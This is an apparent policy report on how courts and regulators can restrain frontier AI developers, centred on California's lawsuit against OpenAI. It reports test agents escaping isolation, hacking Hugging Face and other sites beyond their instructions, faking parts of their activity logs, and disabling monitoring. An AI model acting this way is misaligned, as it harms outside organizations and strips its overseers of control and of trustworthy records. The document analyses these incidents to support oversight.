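On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had voluntarily delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment (getting a model to do what its developers intend). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety measures could keep up with the pace of development.

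In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or 5% to 7% of the delay.

A simple calculation shows how a pause can shrink this much. The version here is an illustration and not the forecasters' own model. Let *T* be the length of the pause, *f* the share of the company's progress that stops during it, and *g* the company's lead over its nearest rival. The first dangerous model, whoever builds it, then arrives later by

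**the smaller of f × T and g**

The share *f* is small for a voluntary training delay because most of the work carries on. Amodei said smaller-scale research would continue. Engineers can use the six weeks to improve the next model's design and run experiments on the computers set aside for training it. The company may then start in January with a better plan and make up much of the lost time. The lead *g* matters because a pause at one company does not slow the others. If a rival is about to reach the same capability, the world gains almost nothing from the pause.

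| What stops for 42 days | Share of progress that stops | Lead over nearest rival | Delay to the first dangerous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company's next large training run | 6% | 30 days | 2.5 days |
| All frontier development at the leading company | 100% | 30 days | 30 days |
| All frontier development at a company level with a rival | 100% | None | None |
| All frontier development everywhere | 100% | Irrelevant | 42 days |

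The inputs are invented, but the pattern holds for any plausible numbers. A court would gain much more time by stopping development than by postponing a single training run, and more still by covering every leading developer. An order that only blocks a release would gain very little time by this calculation, since the company can keep developing the model internally.

A pause can have benefits besides delay, which was not Amodei's stated purpose. Six weeks of security work could prevent a theft of the weights even if dangerous capabilities arrive only two days later. The value of a pause then depends on whether the company does safety work it would otherwise have skipped. Italy's block lasted only four weeks, but OpenAI spent them on changes the regulator had asked for.

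An order to suspend a model should probably end when the developer has met stated conditions, rather than simply after a fixed time. A developer can wait out a fixed period without fixing anything and then rush to catch up. Conditions also give it a reason to fix the problem sooner. Such conditions are harder to write for a frontier model than for a sign-up page, because nobody has a reliable test for whether a model will try to evade its developer's control. A judge could at least require the developer to explain a specific failure, repair it, and repeat the tests in which it occurred.

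### Rivals and risks before release

A regulator can reduce the problem of rivals by addressing the same order to several companies. Companies that try to arrange this among themselves risk being accused of breaking antitrust law. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* describes a suit claiming that the leading US developers did so by agreeing to coordinate efforts to slow down. A government order would largely avoid that objection, because companies that obey it are not conspiring with each other. Whether or not the suit succeeds, it gives cautious developers a reason to prefer an order to a voluntary agreement.

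No US court or European regulator can realistically halt a training run in China, though the European Commission can keep a Chinese company's model off the EU market and California can sue a foreign company that does business in the state. The best Chinese models can be downloaded and are some months behind the leading American ones. Pausing all the American developers for a few weeks would therefore shorten their lead only slightly, while pausing them for a year might eliminate it. This favors short orders aimed at a particular danger over long ones intended to slow the whole field.

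Risks inside the company call for different orders, because blocking a model's release leaves them in place. Even if a model is never released, an agent running on it could break out of a test environment, or a thief could steal its weights. A developer that uses its best model to write code and run experiments may also build the next, more dangerous one sooner. Blocking a release can even make these risks worse if the company responds by concentrating on internal uses, where customers and independent researchers can't notice what goes wrong.

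Amodei's announcement partly addressed this. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. That gives its staff time to find serious faults before the model helps design its successor. But Anthropic can change the rule at any time, and the rule does not bind other developers.

Among the proposals, only Anthropic's court orders and California's cap on recursive self-improvement would clearly let a government intervene at this stage. Both would be difficult to apply. Engineers have to run a model to find out what is wrong with it, so an order against all internal use would also stop them from fixing it. A judge would have to allow testing but forbid research that makes the model more capable, although the same experiment can serve both purposes. Compliance would also be harder to check than when a company takes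 a product off the market, which outsiders can see at once. To learn whether researchers have stopped using a model, a court would need access to the company's usage records or someone on site.

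## Court orders that change how a developer trains and tests

An injunction can change how a company works while its products stay on sale. For example, a judge could order a developer to keep its agents off the internet during tests or to have staff watch every experiment. California's suit against OpenAI is the leading attempt to get such an order against a frontier developer. The suit concerns what happens inside the company before a release, which the EU AI Act does not cover.

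### What California has to prove

One of the two laws Bonta sued under, the Unfair Competition Law, prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and lets a judge issue whatever orders are needed to prevent them. The state has to show that a violation is more likely than not. To prove deception, it only has to show that OpenAI's statements about safety were likely to mislead the public, not that the company meant to mislead anyone.

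The nuisance claim is harder because a public nuisance has to affect a community or a considerable number of people, and the California Supreme Court requires the interference with their rights to be substantial and unreasonable. OpenAI can reply that its agents broke into only one company and did little damage. The California Attorney General argues that any product that relies on a computer system or an internet connection could be next.

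Past wrongdoing alone does not justify an injunction. In *Scripps Health v. Marin* (1999), a California appeals court reversed an injunction because nothing suggested that the defendant would repeat his conduct. OpenAI can therefore argue that it has already fixed the problem, and the state will presumably respond by pointing to the number of incidents.

Bonta does not appear to have asked for a preliminary injunction, which would apply while the case is pending. If he does, he will face an easier test than the federal one in *Winter*, which requires irreparable harm to be likely. Under *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), if a California government will probably win under a law that provides for injunctions, the court presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. If the defendant shows that the order would do it grave or irreparable harm, the judge compares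 the harm to each side.

### Specific terms and contempt

A court can punish someone for violating an order only if the order clearly stated what it required. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order that required LabMD, a medical testing company, to run a reasonable data-security program, because the order gave no standard for judging what was reasonable. The ruling does not bind California's courts, but an order to "test models safely" would have the same defect.

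Private plaintiffs can request specific measures that a judge could quickly check. In April 2026, a woman asked a court for a restraining order concerning a ChatGPT user. *Doe OpenAI Ex Parte Application for TRO* (2026) lists what she wanted OpenAI to do: cut off the user's account, make sure he had not opened new ones, tell her if he tried to get back in, warn other potential victims, and keep his chat logs.

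To punish a company for contempt in California, the state must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the company knew about a valid order, could have obeyed it, and willfully did not. The usual punishment is up to $1,000 and five days in jail for each act. A judge can also jail a person who is able to do what the order requires until he does it. The Unfair Competition Law also sets a penalty of up to $6,000 for each intentional violation of an injunction, with each day counting separately. A year of continuous defiance would cost about $2.2 million, or 17 minutes of revenue at Anthropic's third-quarter rate.

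The fines for violating a California injunction are trivial for a frontier developer, but the threat of jail is serious. Large companies also rarely defy courts openly, because doing so would alarm customers and investors. They are more likely to comply as narrowly as possible and argue about what the order means.

The wording also affects when a developer must comply. In California, an appeal automatically suspends an order to do something, but usually not an order to refrain from something. An appeal could therefore delay an order to "install a monitoring system" for years, while an order to "run no experiments without a monitoring system" could apply at once. The state cannot rely entirely on wording, because a court may consider what the order does in substance.

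### What abatement meant for lead paint

Santa Clara County sued makers of lead paint in 2000, and nine other California cities and counties joined the case. Lead paint in old houses poisons children who swallow the dust and flakes. The governments had to prove that the companies promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing of the danger.

In 2014 a judge ordered ConAgra, NL Industries and Sherwin-Williams to pay $1.15 billion into a fund that would inspect homes for lead paint and make them safe. An appeals court upheld the ruling in 2017, but only for houses built before 1951, because it found too little evidence that the companies had promoted lead paint for homes after that. The trial court then cut the fund to $409 million, and in 2019 the companies settled for $305 million, 19 years after the county sued.

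The case shows that abatement can require a great deal of money, which pays to remove the hazard and is neither a fine nor compensation for past injuries. It also shows that a California court will hold a company responsible for a danger it knowingly helped to create, even long after the sale. But Rhode Island's supreme court rejected a similar lead-paint case in 2008, and Oklahoma's threw out a $465 million opioid judgment in 2021, partly because the manufacturers no longer controlled their products after selling them.

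OpenAI would find that defense difficult because it was running the models itself. Its knowledge of the risk may also be easier to prove than paint makers' knowledge was in the lead paint cases, where lawyers relied on decades-old advertisements and trade records. OpenAI has published warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly ten years.

A contractor can fix the lead paint in a house, but the danger at OpenAI comes from continuing work, so the abatement would mostly consist of rules for that work, much like an injunction. A judge could perhaps also make OpenAI pay for security checks at the organizations its agents entered.

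### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI announced on July 21, 2026, that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI admits in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that models it was testing for hacking ability, with reduced safeguards, got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of both companies' systems. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents accessed five customer datasets.

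The dispute is mostly about what OpenAI knew beforehand and how well it was watching. No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

| Subject | What Bonta alleges | What OpenAI has said |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of the attack | About 700 agents took roughly 17,600 actions over two and a half days | Experimental models compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| Warning signs | OpenAI ignored or missed signs in earlier weeks that agents had escaped | Every major AI lab has identified the same challenge |
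| Monitoring | OpenAI did not set up the continuous monitoring that its own safety policy calls for | It has strengthened safeguards across its research systems since July |
| Other incidents | OpenAI admitted losing control more than 80 times during testing but disclosed only 27 cases | It has published technical reports and notified the organizations affected |
| The investigation | OpenAI failed to substantially comply with a subpoena | It has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office |

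The figures on the agents' actions and the allegation about monitoring come from Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). The safety policy is OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which describes how the company will handle models with dangerous capabilities.

Other incidents have become public since July. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI's agents got into a foreign government's databases of health information and, in a separate attack, gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. In September OpenAI said it was reviewing cases in which agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that agents found public information at the Securities and Exchange Commission and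 posted it elsewhere on the internet, which went beyond their instructions. Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack an Education Department site. OpenAI had not confirmed this.

Most of these incidents did little harm. They still support an injunction because they suggest that OpenAI could not reliably keep its agents inside their tests, and a more capable model might cause much more harm in the same circumstances.

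### What California is asking for

Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI stop the alleged unlawful practices and abate the nuisance. He also wants restitution (the return of money or property that people lost), the surrender of any profits from the violations, and a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and the company OpenAI Group. Xinhua's account doesn't mention any particular test or safeguard. A plaintiff usually asks for an injunction in broad terms, and the lawyers argue about the details once the state is winning or the two sides are negotiating.

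The court will decide how to count violations, and the total depends almost entirely on that.

| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum penalty per defendant |
|---|---|---|
| The whole July attack | 1 | $2,500 |
| Each admitted loss of control | 80 | $200,000 |
| Each agent in the attack | 700 | $1.75 million |
| Each action by an agent | 17,600 | $44 million |
| Each person misled, if there were a million | 1,000,000 | $2.5 billion |

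Counting every action by an agent as a separate violation gives 17,600 violations and a penalty of $44 million, which a company with Anthropic's revenue would earn in under six hours. In the earlier example of a developer that skips a safety test, releasing a model one week sooner brought in about $130 million. An injunction that delayed one release by a week could cost a developer about three times as much as the penalty, and the injunction would also apply to later models.

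The million misled people in the last row are hypothetical, but California courts have counted violations in a similar way. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each deceptive communication. The deception claim against OpenAI could become expensive if the state can show how many people saw the misleading statements. The law requires judges to consider the seriousness of the conduct and the defendant's assets when they set the amount, so they have a lot of discretion to raise or lower it.

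For frontier-level risk, the injunction in this case matters more than the penalty, because even a very large penalty would leave OpenAI free to choose its own precautions.

### The subpoena dispute

California Attorney General Bonta served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI on September 30, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). A coalition of 15 states had also demanded more openness about the attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

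Bonta says that OpenAI sent back public information, "self-serving blog posts", and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and that it refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. In its public reply, quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), OpenAI pointed to the detailed technical report it published and a separate independent report it commissioned. These accounts could both be true, because a company can publish a good report on one incident and still hold back the records of 80 others.

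A lawsuit gives the state stronger tools to get information from a developer. The state's lawyers can demand documents and question employees under oath, and a judge can penalize a party that refuses. A suit can therefore produce useful information about frontier risks even if it never leads to an injunction, although much of that information may stay confidential.

The state also needs those records to write the injunction. If 60 of the 80 incidents came from the same weakness in a test environment, a judge could order OpenAI to fix it. If they had 80 different causes, the order would have to address how OpenAI supervises its experiments in general.

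### What OpenAI changed before any ruling

OpenAI stopped developing its most capable models in July, after the attack, and announced in August that it was slowing down. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company had paused frontier training efforts and was shifting resources toward safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave as reasons the attack and early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might reach the "critical" level of hacking ability in the Preparedness Framework. A report on August 26 described more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and additional monitoring.

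Despite those measures, an internal research model briefly used a configuration mistake to get limited internet access in September, and on September 25 OpenAI again paused the training of its most capable models. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place. It resumed on October 1, after barring internet access for frontier-model training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

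Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that evaluate AI safety, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. OpenAI had started a campaign to look for such weaknesses, so the discovery was partly a success, but the company was training frontier models during those weeks. Boone adds that in early October OpenAI reported that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off.

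California was not responsible for most of these changes. OpenAI first paused development before Bonta announced his investigation in September, and he served the subpoena only one day before training resumed. Fear of lawsuits may have contributed, but OpenAI also had customers to reassure and its own systems to protect, and politicians were already pressing it to slow down. The changes therefore provide little evidence about whether court orders work.

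They do make it harder for OpenAI to argue that precautions are impractical, since it adopted the internet ban itself and kept training. OpenAI also decided when the September pause should end, and it can restore internet access whenever it likes, whereas under an injunction it would first have to persuade a judge.

### Florida's suit and the Meta settlement

Florida sued OpenAI on June 1, 2026, before the attack, over ChatGPT's effects on its users. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) describes ten counts, including deceptive practices, negligence and public nuisance, against five OpenAI entities and Altman personally. The state wants damages, the surrender of profits, and up to $10,000 per violation.

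Florida also asks for changes to the product. OpenClassActions' *Florida Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT* says these include an end to collecting data from children under 13 without verifiable parental consent, and better warnings about ChatGPT's risks. A judge could easily check whether OpenAI had obeyed, but neither change would address agents that escape from a test.

Suing Altman personally could matter more, because a company can treat a penalty as a cost of doing business, while an executive bound by name has his own reasons to make sure people follow the order. But Florida has to prove that he was personally responsible, and the threat of being sued may discourage cautious people from taking executive jobs. The case does not appear to have reached judgment by early December. By Boone's count, at least seven other states have sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's effects on users.

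States have so far obtained the most through settlements. In August 2026, a bipartisan coalition of 51 attorneys general announced a proposed $17 billion settlement with Meta. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) says Meta must make fundamental changes to Instagram and Facebook within months to reduce the risk of harm. The settlement takes effect only if a court approves it and enters it as a consent judgment.

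A company may agree in a settlement to detailed product changes that a judge would hesitate to impose, because its own engineers can say what is feasible and settling gives it certainty. It also gives up any appeal. But settling can take years, and most of the states that reached the agreement with Meta had sued 34 months earlier, in October 2023. At that pace, California and OpenAI would settle in September 2029, several generations of models from now.

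Bonta has already reached one agreement with OpenAI. He approved its new corporate structure in October 2025 after the company made commitments on safety and charitable oversight, according to Daily Journal's *Bonta approves OpenAI restructuring, saying he got concessions* (2025). Delaware's attorney general, who reviewed the same plan, secured a power for the nonprofit's safety committee to halt a model's release. That power did not cover the unreleased models that attacked Hugging Face nine months later, and the other concessions evidently did not keep the test environments secure.

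### Earlier orders against technology companies

Courts and regulators have been ordering technology companies to change their conduct for years, with mixed results.

| Order | What the company had to do | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Google, FTC, 2011 | Stop misrepresenting its privacy practices and run a privacy program | Paid $22.5 million in 2012 over alleged false statements to users of the Safari browser |
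| Twitter, FTC, 2011 | Stop misrepresenting how it protected users' information and run a security program | Paid $150 million in 2022 for allegedly using phone numbers collected for security to target ads |
| Uber and Lyft, California court, 2020 | Stop classifying drivers as independent contractors | An appeals court put the order on hold, and voters changed the law that November |
| Apple, federal court, 2021 | Let apps point users to other ways to pay | A judge found Apple in contempt in 2025, and it changed its rules within days |
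| Meta, US Justice Department, 2022 | Rebuild the system that chose who saw housing ads | Meta introduced a new system in January 2023, and an outside reviewer checked it against numerical targets |

The order against Apple came from a private suit by Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, under the same Unfair Competition Law that Bonta is using. Once the order took effect in January 2024, Apple allowed links to outside payment pages but charged a commission of up to 27% on the resulting sales, so developers had little reason to use them. The judge found that Apple had deliberately evaded the order and referred the matter to prosecutors. The injunction took nearly four years to work, and it worked only because Epic kept going back to court.

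OpenAI could also follow the wording of an order while doing little to serve its purpose. If ordered to keep experimental models off the internet, it could give them a huge offline copy of the web and a few approved connections. That might be a good solution or a loophole, depending on the details, and there would be no party like Epic Games to complain. Outsiders can't see how a frontier developer runs its tests the way they could see Apple's commission on its website.

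The Meta housing case is the most encouraging precedent because it changed how an automated system worked in a way the parties could measure. The Justice Department alleged that Meta's ad-delivery algorithms discriminated illegally, and Meta settled for a penalty of only $115,054, the legal maximum. Meta also had to reduce differences between the people eligible to see a housing ad and the people who saw it. For example, by the end of 2023, the gap in the mix of men and women had to be 10% or less for 91.7% of housing ads.

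Five orders are too few to prove much, and Meta agreed to its targets while Apple fought its order. But the broadest orders, which required Google and Twitter to run a reasonable program and tell the truth about it, both led to new accusations, and their breadth probably contributed.

### Whether a judge can write rules for AI tests

Nobody has a number for safe testing that works as well as Meta's 10%. A court could cap the number of agent escapes, but OpenAI would then have a reason not to look for them. A judge would do better to require specific precautions. The terms below are examples, and California has not necessarily asked for any of them.

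| Possible term | How a judge could check it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Keep models in training off the internet unless a named executive approves an exception in writing | Network records and signed approvals | Approvals may become routine |
| Stop an experiment within an hour if monitoring fails | Logs kept on a separate system | Agents may interfere with the monitoring itself |
| Let outside specialists try to break each new test environment before use | The specialists' reports | They find only the flaws they think of |
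| Follow the Preparedness Framework as published on a given date | Comparison of the document with company records | The framework may be vague or out of date |

An order to follow the developer's own published policies would spare the judge from inventing a standard. Bonta already alleges that OpenAI broke its own policy on monitoring, and a court can hold a company to promises it made to the public. But if courts enforce these policies, developers' lawyers will advise weakening the next version. California's SB 53 limits this problem by requiring large developers to publish a framework, but it lets them decide most of its contents.

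California law also lets judges modify an injunction when the facts or the law have changed materially, or when justice requires it, and either side can ask. In 2026 a frontier developer might need such a change every few months. Each request could take weeks, with opposing experts explaining a new training method to a judge who may have been hearing criminal or family cases the year before. The court can appoint its own technical expert, which would help, but it would also need someone inside the company to report what was happening.

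The order should therefore probably focus on precautions that will still make sense for the next generation of models, such as isolating dangerous experiments, keeping tamper-proof records and ensuring that a human can stop an experiment. A list of approved tests would become outdated much sooner. A judge who required an obsolete test could even make things worse by taking up the time of engineers who should be running a better one.

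### Regulation by lawsuit

Critics of suits like Bonta's call them regulation by lawsuit. They argue that an elected prosecutor and a single judge would in effect set national policy for a technology that most prosecutors and judges barely understand, using laws that don't mention AI. California's legislature debated frontier AI in 2025 and chose disclosure rules with modest penalties, and a court that imposed testing rules would go well beyond that choice. OpenAI would also learn the rules only after a court had found that it broke them, while its competitors carried on as before.

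In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI says that governments should enact safety and security requirements and that the whole industry needs stronger standards. It also calls for common frameworks across jurisdictions, which a series of state lawsuits is unlikely to produce.

Supporters of these orders can reply that a legislature did pass the Unfair Competition Law, and made it broad because lawmakers cannot list every harmful practice in advance. A ban on deceiving the public does not become unfair to a company because its product is new. Waiting for a tailored statute also allows more harm when agents are already breaking into other organizations' systems. Lawmakers can change the law if they dislike the result. Uber, Lyft and their allies spent more than $200 million on a ballot measure to exempt themselves from the rule behind the 2020 injunction, and the measure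 passed before the order took effect.

That example also supports the critics, since it suggests that a rich enough defendant can get voters to overturn a judge's order, and a frontier developer could afford to try.

The critics are most persuasive when the state wants a judge to design a testing program from scratch, and much less persuasive when it wants a court to order OpenAI to keep its published promises and stop its agents from attacking strangers' computers. Such attacks would be unlawful if a human employee carried them out.

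Their complaint about singling out one company is partly right. An injunction binds the defendant and the people acting with it, so Anthropic and Google could keep testing as they liked. Four nonprofits are trying to cover the industry with one case. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, and argues that none of them has a realistic plan to prevent further harm. But since 2004 private plaintiffs have had to show that they lost money or property because of the unfair practice, and the nonprofits may struggle to show this. An attorney general doesn't have to show such a loss and could bring the same case against all five.

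Both complaints rely heavily on the developers' own statements. Bonta cites OpenAI's admissions, and the nonprofits cite Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that AI's future goes very badly. Such statements are fair evidence that the companies knew of the danger, but citing them also gives the companies' lawyers a reason to advise saying less in the future. That matters because regulators learn about most incidents from the developers. A court could reduce this effect by lowering penalties for companies that disclose problems promptly, while still ordering them to fix those problems.

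## Orders to disclose information

By Bonta's count, OpenAI has not disclosed most of the cases in which it lost control of agents during testing. To learn about them, a regulator can look for a law that already requires developers to report such cases, or demand the records in an investigation. If the company broke the law, a settlement or court order can also require it to disclose more in the future. Strictly speaking, only disclosure required because of a breach is a remedy, but regulators can rarely obtain a remedy without information, so reporting laws and investigations matter too.

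### Standing duties to report

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and explain any material change to it within 30 days (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025). They must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. They may redact trade secrets and security details if they describe what they removed and keep the unredacted version for five years.

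The developer gives other information only to the state. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it sends the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. These summaries and all incident reports are exempt from California's public records law.

New York's RAISE Act copies much of this and takes effect on January 1, 2027. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the final version. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents.

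| Law | Who receives incident reports | Deadline | Maximum penalty for not reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery | $1 million |
| RAISE Act | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| AI Act | The European Commission's AI Office | "Without undue delay" | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

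Both state laws also require developers to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In Europe, a voluntary code of practice that OpenAI has signed sets specific deadlines for what counts as "undue delay", such as five days for a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days for a first report of a death.

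New York's 72-hour reporting period starts once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. This makes it harder to delay a report by prolonging an internal inquiry, which is roughly what OpenAI did in Australia. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that the company waited a month to tell the government that an agent had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologized and said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

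SB 53 has an odd gap in its penalties. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents too, but the penalty clause covers only large ones.

### What counts as an incident

The deadlines apply only to reportable incidents, which the state laws define narrowly. Under SB 53, a developer has to report the theft of a frontier model's weights only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied OpenAI's best model, SB 53 would not require OpenAI to tell California until someone was hurt or killed. Lawmakers considered a broader rule but narrowed several categories to incidents that actually cause harm, according to the California State Assembly analysis.

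California's conclusion that the attack on Hugging Face fell below the reporting threshold is debatable. SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, unless this happens in a test designed to bring out such deception. Mission Local reports that METR found the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, and they did so during a hacking test, which was not designed to bring out deception. But the deception must also show a materially increased risk of catastrophe, and the state can reasonably say that stealing the answers to a test does not show this.

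OpenAI's August 21 request to strengthen SB 53 would close part of this gap. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), the company wants the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, require developers to monitor them for serious incidents, and strengthen cybersecurity protections throughout development. OpenAI would define a serious incident as conduct that could get past another organization's security and compromise its confidential information.

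That definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face. It would probably not cover the incident OpenAI reported in October, in which agents turned off the company's own monitoring, because no other organization's data was at stake. For frontier-level risk, an agent that can turn off its developer's monitoring is at least as worrying as one that steals test answers.

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026) proposes a wider reporting duty that would include near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines a near miss as an event that could have caused harm but did not. Regulators would get many more reports, most of them about trivial events. But if disasters are rare, near misses are most of what a regulator can learn from before one happens.

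### What OpenAI told the European Commission

OpenAI did report the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office. Its record on two other incidents, both from May 2026, is less clear.

| Incident | How the public learned of OpenAI's role | Report to the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | OpenAI announced it on July 21, five days after Hugging Face disclosed a breach by an unknown agent | Yes |
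| Agents used a German-language wiki as a message board | Reuters reported it, and OpenAI confirmed it on September 5 | Accounts conflict |
| Agents targeted RubyGems, a software registry | Independent researchers published their findings on September 11 | No formal report by September 18 |

The dispute over timing concerns the wiki incident. Cornelißen writes that the Commission confirmed on September 7 that it had received a report about the incident, but its spokesman would not say when. OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the incident for weeks. But Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) says that OpenAI never reported it. The accounts may differ because the Commission was confirming the Hugging Face report. If so, OpenAI failed to report the wiki incident at all, rather than reporting it late, assuming the law required a report.

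OpenAI said its agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, but it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly, because the company reported only the worst of the known cases.

Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the attack involving Hugging Face. The AI Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, disruption of critical infrastructure or serious harm to property, and Fischer and Presta doubt that the attack qualifies. The Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it isn't binding. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks the attack probably falls outside the reporting rules because the Act exempts testing before release.

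The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* replies that one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe. MLex (2026) adds that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, although it is unclear whether an escape from a closed test counts as such testing. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes that OpenAI had to report this attack but that developers may not have to report the next one. The case for a duty to report is strongest where a released model took part, which is partly luck. An unreleased model that escapes on its own may be more dangerous, and the law covers it less clearly.

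### The AI Office's first requests

A regulator that doubts a company's report can demand more information. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). A Commission spokesman said they went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

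The requests covered two subjects. One was copyright and the summaries of training data that developers have to publish. The other was the security of the most advanced models, and Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) suggests that only selected developers got those questions. The AI Office asked them:

- how they protect their models and buildings, including against theft of a model by another AI system
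- what access they give outside evaluators, and what they do about the evaluators' recommendations
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release

These are good questions for frontier-level risk, but the companies that most needed to answer them may not have received them at first. Cornelißen reports that the August requests went mainly to companies that were not already in informal talks with the AI Office, and OpenAI and Anthropic were already in such talks.

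By October that had changed. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies over agents that had hacked outside organizations. According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office had sent the companies requests after it found the documents they volunteered insufficient.

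The Commission does not appear to have published any of the answers by early December. A company that fails to answer, or answers incompletely or misleadingly, risks a fine (Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). The AI Office can also interview staff (Fortune, 2026). California's attorney general got little from a subpoena to OpenAI and had to file a lawsuit to get comparable leverage.

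Even a developer's good answers may omit important information. Martino Lena (2026) points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that a developer decides what "safe" means, which test result is conclusive and when to stop testing, but does not have to disclose these as decisions. A regulator could ask about them directly, for example by asking who decided that a test environment was secure enough, what evidence that person had, and whether anyone objected.

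### Disclosure after a breach

The best-known AI settlement focused on disclosure is Texas's 2024 agreement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarizes patients' conditions for hospital staff. Pieces had advertised that its software had a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, meaning it almost never made a serious factual error. At least four major Texas hospitals were using the software. The state's attorney general, Ken Paxton, alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty.

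For five years, Pieces must explain what any such figure in its advertising means and how it calculated it, or hire an independent auditor to back it up. It must also tell all its customers what kinds of data and models it used, what the software's known limits are, and how someone could misuse the software. Texas can use any breach of the agreement as initial proof that Pieces violated the state's consumer-protection law, which allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation.

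One strength of the agreement is that the information goes to hospitals, which have professional buyers and strong reasons to care about errors. But there is no public evidence on whether the hospitals read the documents or changed how they used the software.

In 2025 the FTC settled a similar case against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. The company claimed the tool was 98% accurate, but according to the FTC, tests on general text showed 53% accuracy, barely better than chance. Workado had to email its customers about the settlement and submit compliance reports to the FTC for several years. The customers had already paid by then, so the email mostly helped those deciding whether to keep using the tool.

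A settlement with a frontier developer could go much further. It could require OpenAI, for example, to report every loss of control to the attorney general within 72 hours and attach the logs, even if no one was hurt. A legislature might hesitate to impose this duty on every developer, but a court could justify it for a company that had concealed incidents.

The US Constitution limits what a state can make a company publish. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined hate speech and misinformation, because that part probably violated the companies' right to free speech. An order to report plain facts, such as the number and dates of incidents, is much safer from a legal challenge than one that makes a company give its opinion of how dangerous its models are.

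### What developers have published so far

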